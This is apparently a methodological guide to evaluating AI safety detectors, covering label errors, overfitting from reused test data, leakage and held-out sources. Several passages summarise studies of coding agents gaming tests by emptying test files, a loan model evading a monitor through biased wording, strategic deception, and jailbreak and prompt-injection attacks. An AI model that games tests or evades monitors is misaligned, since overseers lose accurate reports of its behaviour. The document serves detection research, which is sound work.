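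The human labels have weaknesses too. Reviewers saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Only one person read each response, so De Negri and colleagues could not measure how often reviewers would disagree. But the comparison shows why an evaluator should check the part of the label that the reported measure depends on, because near-perfect agreement about whether a loop occurs did not guarantee agreement about when it starts.

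### When a screen chooses which cases to label

Careful labelling is expensive, so researchers often use a cheap screen to choose which cases to label carefully. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built detectors of reward hacking, in which a coding agent cheats to earn a passing grade, for example by deleting the test that exposes its bug. They collected 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems and used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

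At first, the judge read only attempts that had passed or changed the visible tests and had a solution of at least 20 characters. All other attempts counted as honest. Jiang and colleagues then checked a random sample of 1,000 unread attempts from problems where the agent could edit the tests, and found cheating in 104. In 99 of those, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length rule had excluded them from the judge's review.

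Having the judge read many more attempts added 8,413 cases of cheating. In the test data, the number of cases rose from 5,940 to 7,944, so the first labels had missed a quarter of the cheating in the final set.

The new labels changed the detectors' scores. A language model prompted to look for cheating went from an AUROC of 0.683 to 0.785. Nobody had trained this monitor on either set of labels, so the whole change came from the test labels. (Jiang and colleagues compute AUROC within each programming problem and average the results, so that a detector gets no credit for recognising problems that invite cheating.)

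Jiang and colleagues retrained two probe-based detectors on the new labels, and the detectors' ranking reversed. One rose from 0.980 to 0.987, while the other fell from 0.982 to 0.974. The researchers attribute the fall to a near-tie between two options when choosing how many probes to combine. The runner-up option would have scored 0.989.

Detectors can also learn the screen. Two detectors that Jiang and colleagues had trained on the first labels usually gave the emptied test files lower scores than honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20. A simple baseline had an input that was set only for attempts the judge had read. It reached an AUROC of 0.883 on problems with locked tests, even though its other inputs described edits to the tests and so were uninformative there. The researchers dropped that version of the baseline.

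The judge never read 36,661 of the attempts. In a sample of 901 from this group, five were cheating, which suggests about 200 in the whole group. When Jiang and colleagues changed labels at random at that rate, the gaps between detectors moved by up to 0.006. They therefore treat gaps of 0.002 to 0.006 in their main comparison as within the noise, even though some of their confidence intervals exclude zero. Those intervals are calculated as if the labels were correct.

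*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has no comparable check on the cases its screen left out. It audits four language-model judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. The audit used several methods to attack four models with 100 harmful requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges performed close to chance. One of them, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's answers, depending on the attack, so a better threshold would not have made it reliable. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since on some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

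People labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This screen removed the refusals and irrelevant text that make up most answers to jailbreak attempts, which judges tend to classify correctly. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 200 of 1,000 answers, and another judge is right about 98% of the 800 unflagged answers but only half of the flagged ones. That judge is 88% accurate overall, but an audit of the flagged answers alone would report 50%. The finding therefore concerns how well judges separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones, not how accurate they are on all answers to jailbreak attempts.

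That narrower finding still matters for how researchers score attacks. One method in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variants of a request, and researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even a low false-positive rate can then produce many false successes. The paper therefore multiplies reported success rates by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody looked for them. If the study had also labelled a random sample of the unflagged answers and weighted it by the size of that group, it could have estimated both kinds of error.

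*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports some of its counts inconsistently. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one. The first figure matches the 2,370 labels its authors made plus 4,272 from a labelling service. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. StrongREJECT's precision on this data is therefore 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are. The counts seem more likely to be right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each step up its five-point scale of harm. The sample with equal numbers of each class is less affected, but the paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%.

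### Accurate labels for the wrong property

Jiang and colleagues also compared two definitions of cheating. The first counts an attempt as cheating if the agent tampered with the tests or took another shortcut, whether or not it worked. The second also requires the attempt to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another visible test has cheated only under the first definition.

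On problems with editable tests, a probe trained on attempted cheating had an AUROC of 0.990 when the test labels also marked attempts. When the labels marked only successful cheating, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.815, because failed attempts that the probe had rightly scored high now counted against it. The 0.815 figure is also less certain, because the test data had only 333 successful cheats on these problems, and 80% of them were on three problems.

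Training on successful cheating did much more damage. The same kind of probe then had an AUROC of 0.149 for attempted cheating, so an honest attempt outscored a cheating one about 85% of the time. The training labels had counted thousands of failed cheats as honest work.

Another possible explanation was that the training data contained few successful examples of test tampering, because almost all the successful cheats came from problems with locked tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with editable tests, with 294 cheating examples under each definition. The AUROC for detecting attempts was 0.990 after training on attempts and 0.177 after training on successes. The probe trained on successes still separated successful cheats from honest passes well (0.930), but it usually ranked failed cheats below honest failures (0.158).

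The reversal did not occur on problems with locked tests, where detectors trained on successes still ranked failed cheats above honest failures, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.99. Success labels may therefore be a usable substitute for attempt labels in some settings, but an evaluator can find out whether they are only by labelling attempts too. An operator who wants to know whether an agent tries to cheat needs attempt labels either way.

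### Deception, where confident labels are missing

For some targets, researchers do not yet know how to produce reliable labels. One example is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks such examples because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

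A strategy is hard to tell from a reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, while an opossum plays dead by instinct. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or just acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to think others believe and see whether its behaviour changes.

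A second problem is that labels can count role-play as dishonesty. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well and described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a novel. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They caution that the model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

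A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always ended its MASK personas. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, saying so is a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

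- **Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to elicit, but the evaluator still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, as the slanted loan summaries suggest.
- **Using the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes down a plan to deceive gives the evaluator a clear label. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a test cannot distinguish a deception detector from a detector of written plans. More capable models may also be able to deceive without writing out a plan.
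- **Training a known belief into a model.** Researchers can train a model on invented documents until it seems to accept a false fact, and then study how it lies about it. They still have to check whether the model believes the fact, and other researchers have found that this training sometimes fails, especially with implausible facts.
- **Studying deception as it arises in realistic tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. However, realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
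- **Relying on generalisation from simple cases.** A detector trained on instructed lies may turn out to catch strategic ones. Without confident examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether it does.

Smith and colleagues rely mainly on case studies, many of them on Google's own models, and do not estimate what share of the labels in existing benchmarks is wrong. Their argument therefore shows that high scores on those benchmarks cannot establish that a detector catches strategic deception, but it leaves open whether the detectors do catch it. They think the problem can be solved, and see most promise in realistic agent tasks and in research on how stable a model's beliefs are across contexts. In the meantime, a developer can make a narrower claim that matches the labels, such as "flags answers that contradict a fact given in the system prompt".

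## Account for every use of the development data

Developers test a detector many times while they build it. Each time they act on a result, they fit the detector a little more closely to the examples they tested it on. Its score on those examples then tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones, even if every label is correct. How much the score overstates performance depends on how many complete versions of the detector the developers compared, how many examples they scored, and how they decided what to try next.

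### How test data become development data

A test set becomes development data when a result on it changes the detector, the test or what the developers report. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list several routine uses of this kind, including tuning settings, selecting features and deciding when to stop training. The company with the email assistant might make seven such choices:

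- **Layer:** it trains a probe on each layer of the model and keeps the best.
- **Prompt:** it rewords a monitor's instructions until the monitor catches more injections.
- **Training mix:** it adds newsletters to the training data because the detector keeps flagging them.
- **Stopping point:** it saves the detector at intervals during training and keeps the version that scores highest.
- **Threshold:** it picks the threshold with the best-looking TPR and FPR.
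- **Dropped examples:** it removes emails as "ambiguous" after seeing the detector get them wrong.
- **Decision to publish:** it announces a result only if the new version beats the old one.

The last two uses leave the detector unchanged but still inflate the reported score. Dropping only emails the detector got wrong can't lower its accuracy, because mislabelled emails stay in when its output matches the wrong label. A fairer clean-up would review a random sample without looking at the detector's output.

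Publishing only good results has a similar effect, even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates the bias for a change that makes a system worse by one standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score). If developers accept the change only when it looks like an improvement, the measured effect of an accepted change is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

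Development scores are still useful for comparing candidates, since all of them face the same cases. They are also useful for finding faults. If the detector flags every newsletter, that fault is real however the developers found it. But the selected candidate's development score is a biased estimate of its performance on new cases.

### The best of 50 candidates

Suppose the company scores 50 candidates on 500 cases. Each is truly 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. By luck, some will score above 90% and some below. For K candidates with true accuracy p, scored on n cases, the best score is on average about

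p + κ × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where κ is the expected largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The square root is the standard error, here 1.34 percentage points, and κ is 2.25 for 50 candidates. The best candidate should therefore score about 93%, although it is no better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The gap between the best candidate's measured score and its true score grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 2 points for 10 candidates to about 4 for 1,000. Halving the gap takes four times as many cases. Only the dangerous cases count toward a TPR. If the set contains 100 of them and every candidate has a true TPR of 90%, the best of 50 candidates will have a measured TPR of about 96%.

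Usually some candidates really are better than others, so the winner's high score reflects both quality and luck. If the candidates' true accuracies also vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1.34 points, the winner will score about 94% and have a true accuracy of about 92%. Choosing it was worthwhile, but half of its apparent advantage over the average candidate is luck.

The excess is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated. Fifty copies of one detector would all get the same score, so choosing the highest would not inflate it. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.5 points. Errors the candidates share can still make all the scores too high or too low, but neither is more likely than the other.

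In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck had inflated the top scores in 14 benchmark rankings of language models and agents. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. It would have been nearly 5 if all the entries had been equally able and independent, but most were too weak to win by luck, and the strongest probably share many errors. For example, the two tied for first place both use Claude 4.5 Opus.

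Even 0.9 points matters when top scores are close, since 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked each leader on a random half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, partly because scores on half the tasks are noisier than scores on all of them.

### When each result guides the next attempt

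The formula assumes that the developers list their candidates before scoring any. Developers who use each result to decide what to try next can overfit far more. Suppose that half of 500 cases are dangerous and that 500 detectors answer at random. The best detector will be about 57% accurate on those cases. But if a developer reverses every detector that scores below 50% and lets all 500 vote, the majority vote will be about 79% accurate on those cases and 50% on new ones. Keeping every prompt line or training example that slightly raises the score has a similar effect.

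Hu and Tang measured the effect of repeated selection in loops that improve prompts automatically. In each round, a small Qwen language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a fixed set of items. The tasks were sorting questions by topic and solving math word problems. The final score on the fixed set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

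Reusing the same items also limits the overstatement, because a version that won by luck is hard to beat on the items where it was lucky. With 16 items, versions accepted in the first round overstated their gains by about 9 points. After 11 to 20 rounds, the overstatement had grown to about 14 points, much less than one lucky win per round would produce. Developers who tune a monitor's prompt with an automatic optimiser face the same problem. In tests of two popular optimisers with 16 validation items, the overstatement reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

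Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test set safely by limiting what each query reveals. The analyst can query the test data only through their algorithm, Thresholdout. If a candidate's results on the training and test data are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise the analyst gets the test result with random noise added. If the examples are drawn independently from one population, the number of queries allowed grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often. A second algorithm can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is above 80%. Developers can use the idea without the algorithm by asking a colleague to report only whether a candidate reached a target, not the score or the list of errors.

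Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. Researchers had scored image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years before *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested them on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure closely. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, even though their designers had more chance to adapt to the old test set. This suggests that the drop came from small differences between the old and new photographs rather than from overfitting.

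That result is weaker evidence about a safety test with 100 dangerous cases. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so chance typically shifts a score by about 0.2 percentage points. With 100 dangerous cases and a true TPR of 90%, chance typically shifts the measured TPR by 3 percentage points.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selection also happens before publication, where readers can't see it. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

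To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. If the roughly ±21-point intervals are 95% intervals, the higher of the two scores would exceed the model's true score by about 6 points on average.

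The two sides disagree more about how much testing many variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation gives the variants an arbitrary spread of scores and so mixes real differences with luck. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points.

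LMArena is right to separate the two. A company that tests 27 variants and releases the best one may well have a better model, and it deserves the part of the score that reflects this. Outsiders don't know how much of Meta's gain was luck, because the private scores have not been published.

LMArena adds that the effect of luck on a score disappears as new visitors vote. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. A fixed set of safety cases receives no new data, so the part of a classifier's score that is due to luck remains until someone collects new cases.

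### Leakage through duplicates and families

Developers can also overfit to a test without looking at it, if some of its examples are in the training data. The simplest case is an exact duplicate. Of the 207 duplicates in Gao's refusal data, 52 were also among the requests Gao used to set thresholds.

Gao identified the duplicates without looking at labels or scores. Removing them hardly changed the results, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.942. A classifier that can memorise more of its training data might have gained more from the duplicates, and the developers can't tell without rescoring it with the duplicates removed.

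Paraphrases are harder to spot than exact duplicates. Suppose a company writes five variants of each attack and randomly assigns 80% of all rows to training. The probability that a test row has at least one other variant of the same attack in the training data is then 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A high score may show only that the detector recognises reworded versions of attacks from its training data. Agent tests have the same problem when two runs share a task, so Gao kept all runs of each user task on the same side of the split.

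*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, groups each original example with all its paraphrased and disguised versions and assigns the whole group to the training, validation or test data. For two of the additional test sets, Shire and Kim also compared newly generated texts with the training data and removed near-duplicates, using overlapping character sequences and a similarity cut-off of 0.90. The grouping catches paraphrases that share few words, while the text comparison catches copies whose origin nobody recorded.

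Prompts from one family can also appear in different test sets. Shire and Kim report that all 405 prompts in their set of disguised attacks, and 2,288 of the 2,297 in a set balanced by attack type, come from the main test. They describe the other additional sets as unique, based on exact text matching. But one of these sets tests unusual formatting, and its harmless prompts are altered versions of 333 prompts from another, which tests harmless texts that resemble attacks. A detector that flags a prompt in one set may also flag its altered versions in the other, so the two false-positive rates are not independent evidence.

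Splitting by family doesn't remove a style shared by the training and test data. In the main test, 24% of the rows are paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini wrote from templates, and the training data contain paraphrases made the same way. The best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on these rows and 0.983 on the rest. Leakage can also occur if a detector's publisher trained it on the benchmark's inputs.

### A log of data use

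Developers can't reconstruct these choices reliably months later, so they need to write them down as they go. A log has one row for each time anyone, or any automatic optimiser, scores a candidate or reads examples. The email company's might begin like this:

| Date | Data | What the company scored | What it saw | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Development set, version 1 | Probes on 32 layers | 32 TPRs | Kept layer 18 |
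| 10 March | Development set, version 1 | 18 training mixes | 18 TPRs and every false alarm | Added newsletters |
| 17 March | Development set, version 1 | The current probe | Every error | Dropped 40 emails, making version 2 |
| 24 March | Source C | Three finished versions | Three TPRs | Kept the second |

The first two rows show that the company compared 50 candidates. If 500 of the development emails contain injections and the true TPR is about 90%, luck could have added about 3 points to the winner's measured TPR. This estimate is rough because the company chose the training mixes after seeing the results for layers. The third row explains why scores on versions 1 and 2 are not comparable. The last row shows that source C became development data when the company acted on its result, as any final test would.

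The log has to include abandoned candidates, because the excess depends on how many candidates the company tried, not how many it kept. Gao's study includes such a record, which lists every line of work that produced results, including the failures. Shire and Kim publish a checksum for each data file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Adding a checksum to each row of the log would show which version of the data the company used, but not how often anyone had looked at the data.

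### Nested cross-validation when data are scarce

A company with only 600 expert-labelled emails may not want to set any aside. It could instead use ordinary cross-validation, dividing the emails into five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has served as the test. But if the company also uses the average score to choose among 50 candidates, the winner's average is too high for the same reason as before.

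Nested cross-validation scores each chosen candidate on data that wasn't used to choose it. The company sets the first group aside and runs ordinary cross-validation within the other four to choose a candidate. It retrains that candidate on all four groups and scores it once on the first. It then repeats the process with each of the other groups set aside, and averages the five scores. With 50 candidates, this takes 1,005 training runs.

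This remedy is only partial, because the average describes the company's procedure for choosing and training a detector rather than the detector it ships. The five rounds may pick different candidates, and the company will probably train the final detector on all 600 emails. The method also corrects only for choices made inside the loop. If someone designed the candidates after reading all 600 emails, those emails have influenced every round. Each family of emails must still stay within one group. Even then, the result applies only to the sources that the emails came from.

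*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method for tuned prompts, called SIREN. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two, using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The paper reports that the best candidate's score on the full pool is 1 to 3 points above its reference value. Much of that gap comes from the choice of reference rather than from luck. The weights are nearly equal (about 52% and 48% for candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30%), so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, which a good winner should beat. A better comparison is with another method in the study, which picks a single winner on one half, scores it on the other, and averages the results over ten splits. The best score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this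 average.

Even a small untouched set helps. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of an instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so they could detect a gain overstated by 15 points but not one overstated by 3.

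## Hold out whole sources

Splitting by family keeps rewordings of training attacks out of the test set, but the training and test data still come from the same collections. The email company might train its detector on a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless staff emails. If every staff email ends with a signature and no attack does, a detector that only checks for signatures will classify every email in a random test split correctly. It will miss injections in real emails, because those have signatures too.

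Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. When the examples for each label come from a different collection, any regular difference between the two collections can serve as a shortcut, including length, formatting, topic and language. Testing on a source held out of training can expose the problem, because a new collection may not follow the same patterns.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes for seven language models on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two sets. They caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

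To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%, so they had been reacting largely to phrasing. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

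Training on one collection of each class is an extreme case. More varied training data should make shortcuts less reliable, but the test still has to measure how much the classifier relies on them.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

A single held-out collection may happen to be easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out testing therefore gives every collection a turn:

1. Merge collections that share an origin, and remove prompts that occur in more than one.
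2. Fix every choice about the detector, such as the layer that a probe reads.
3. Set one collection aside and train the detector from scratch on all the others. Any other step that learns from data, such as rescaling the inputs or setting a threshold, also uses only those others.
4. Score the collection that was set aside.
5. Put it back, set the next one aside, and repeat until every collection has had its turn.
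6. Report the result for each collection, along with their unweighted average.

Holding out each of the 17 collections in turn produces 17 slightly different detectors. As with nested cross-validation, their average score describes the company's method for building detectors, not the specific detector it ships.

### The gap across 18 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary prompts and emails. Two datasets used the same password game, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text, and six contain both.

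The main detector was a linear probe on the last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data, it reached an AUROC of 0.996. With whole datasets held out, it reached 0.912. A harmless prompt therefore outscored an attack in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%. The gap was as large or larger in two of the three other models:

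| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation would have ranked the four detectors as practically equal, and it didn't show which datasets would be hard when held out. On the six datasets with official test splits, holding out the whole dataset lowered accuracy by between 1 point (from 97.9% to 96.7%) and 25 points (from 94.5% to 69.1%). The two figures in each pair come from different samples of the dataset, so the individual gaps are approximate. A dataset that is easy for one model can be hard for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

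Datasets with only one class make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't account for the whole gap. On five mixed datasets, excluding a sixth that is 95% malicious, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was held out of training.

### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

Fomin first looked for shortcuts by training a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many thousands of features, with only a few active at once. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The information needed for a shortcut was therefore available, but this doesn't show that the detector used it.

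The second way was to see which features lost their importance when a dataset left the training data. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full detector and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma. These shares depend a good deal on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

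Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector lowered its AUROC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Nor did any of seven attempted remedies close it:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second classifier cannot recognise the dataset | +0.4 |
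| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give examples from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but more mildly | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Even the gain of 0.7 points may be partly luck, because it was the best of seven results. Scores on some individual datasets also changed far more than the averages. Removing the 16 directions raised the score on one set of email injections by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Fomin takes this as a sign that the information identifying a dataset overlaps with the information identifying an attack, and that a developer therefore cannot simply delete one and keep the other. The methods were not tuned exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

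### The result depends on what is held out

A held-out dataset may have close relatives in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both collections of plainly harmful requests. The probe was right on 71% of their prompts when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but on only 45% when Fomin held out both. Holding out all the jailbreaks or all the indirect injections lowered performance by only about one point more than holding out single datasets.

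Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a much sharper drop. They studied detectors for telling whether a text breaks a written rule, using four datasets about compliance with laws and professional codes and seven about general safety. Their detector compares a text's activations with the average difference between acceptable and violating examples. Its mean AUROC was 0.849 when it had examples from the test dataset and 0.728 when that dataset was held out. A model that only counts words also averaged 0.728 on the held-out datasets.

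They then withheld a whole family of datasets. The detector had a mean AUROC of 0.552 on the safety datasets when trained only on the compliance datasets. When trained only on the safety datasets, it had a mean of 0.476 on the compliance datasets, with 0.294 on financial questions and 0.314 on legal ones, both well below chance. Reversing the scores would turn 0.294 into 0.706, but nobody would know to reverse them without labels from that dataset.

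The AUROC did not fall on one compliance dataset, OmniCompliance. It was 0.784, compared with 0.783 when the other three compliance datasets were in the training data, so training on them hadn't helped. Training on one dataset at a time shows why. Six of the seven safety datasets, used alone, produced better rankings of OmniCompliance cases than the legal dataset did, and four produced better rankings than any of the other compliance datasets did. Grouping by topic had put OmniCompliance in the wrong family, at least for this detector. An evaluator who plans to hold out families should use such pairwise tests to check which datasets resemble each other.

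In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, accuracy was only slightly lower on a held-out domain. The researchers trained a detector to judge whether a web agent's recorded actions violated a policy, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The recordings came from five domains: a forum, a map, a code-hosting site, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the domains used for training and 90.8% on the one held out.

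The most likely explanation is that the five domains differ in little except the website. The same agent produced all the recordings, and the researchers converted them to the same text format. GPT-4o drafted the policies for all five domains. The same language model labelled all the pairs of policies and recordings, and people reviewed doubtful cases. Holding out the shop also leaves its administration pages in the training data.

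Wen and colleagues argue that a detector that relied on artifacts of the data would have done much worse on an unseen domain. That is true of artifacts specific to one website, but not of those that all five share. For instance, the researchers created some of the harmless examples by pairing recordings with randomly chosen policies from the same domain. A detector could learn to answer "no violation" whenever the policy is irrelevant to the actions, and this would work on every website. The labelling model's tendencies are also the same across all five websites. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the existing labels, about as often as the detector did on unseen domains.

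The detectors differ too. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tens of thousands of examples, while Sadhu and colleagues used about ten pairs of examples per dataset and no fine-tuning. A larger model with more data may learn something more general. Testing the web-agent detector on recordings from another agent, with policies and labels from another team, would help distinguish between the explanations. Deleting the policy from each input would also help. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from OmniCompliance cases, their detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.95, so it had not needed the rule.

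A source-held-out result therefore supports a claim about new sources that differ from the training data about as much as the held-out sources differed from each other. Wen and colleagues' result supports a claim about another website with the same agent and labelling process, and Fomin's supports one about another public dataset of attacks or harmless prompts. Neither result covers an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it, as Fomin points out.

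### One-class sources and pooled scores

AUROC compares dangerous cases with harmless ones, so it can't be computed for a source that contains only one class. Such a source can still provide a TPR or an FPR at a given threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, Fomin's Llama probe caught 43% of the requests in HarmBench and 91% of those in AdvBench. It flagged 17% of the emails in one harmless dataset and 0.4% of the prompts in another.

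David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also computed AUROC for sources that contain only attacks. Of their 13 datasets, nine contain attacks but only four contain both classes. They ranked each dataset's attacks against the same pool of harmless prompts, which gave nine comparable figures instead of four. However, differences in style between the attacks and the pool can again help the detector. The pool also has to stay out of the training data.

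Leaving one-class sources out of an average is simpler, but it changes what the average covers. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained models to predict whether a guard model's decisions were correct, and held out each of 13 datasets in turn. On some datasets, the guard's decisions were all correct or all wrong. The paper's average accuracies cover all 13 datasets, but the average AUROCs beside them cover only the datasets with both correct and wrong decisions.

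Another option is to pool the cases from all sources and compute a single AUROC, but a detector can then score well by recognising the source. Suppose source X has 90 attacks and 10 harmless texts, and source Y has 10 attacks and 90 harmless texts. A detector gives random scores between 0.6 and 0.9 to everything from X, and between 0.1 and 0.4 to everything from Y. Its AUROC within each source is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless text in which the attack scores higher. The attack scores higher in all 8,100 pairs of an attack from X and a harmless text from Y, in none of the 100 pairs of an attack from Y and a harmless text from X, and in half of the 1,800 pairs from the same source. The pooled AUROC is therefore (8,100 + 900) / 10,000, or 0.90.

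Pooling can also make a detector look worse, if it ranks cases well within each source but gives higher scores to everything from one source. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports pooled and per-source AUROC for language models prompted to recognise reward hacking in data from six sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash had a pooled AUROC of 0.962 and a per-source average of 0.943. GPT-5 Nano had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 and a per-source average of 0.857.

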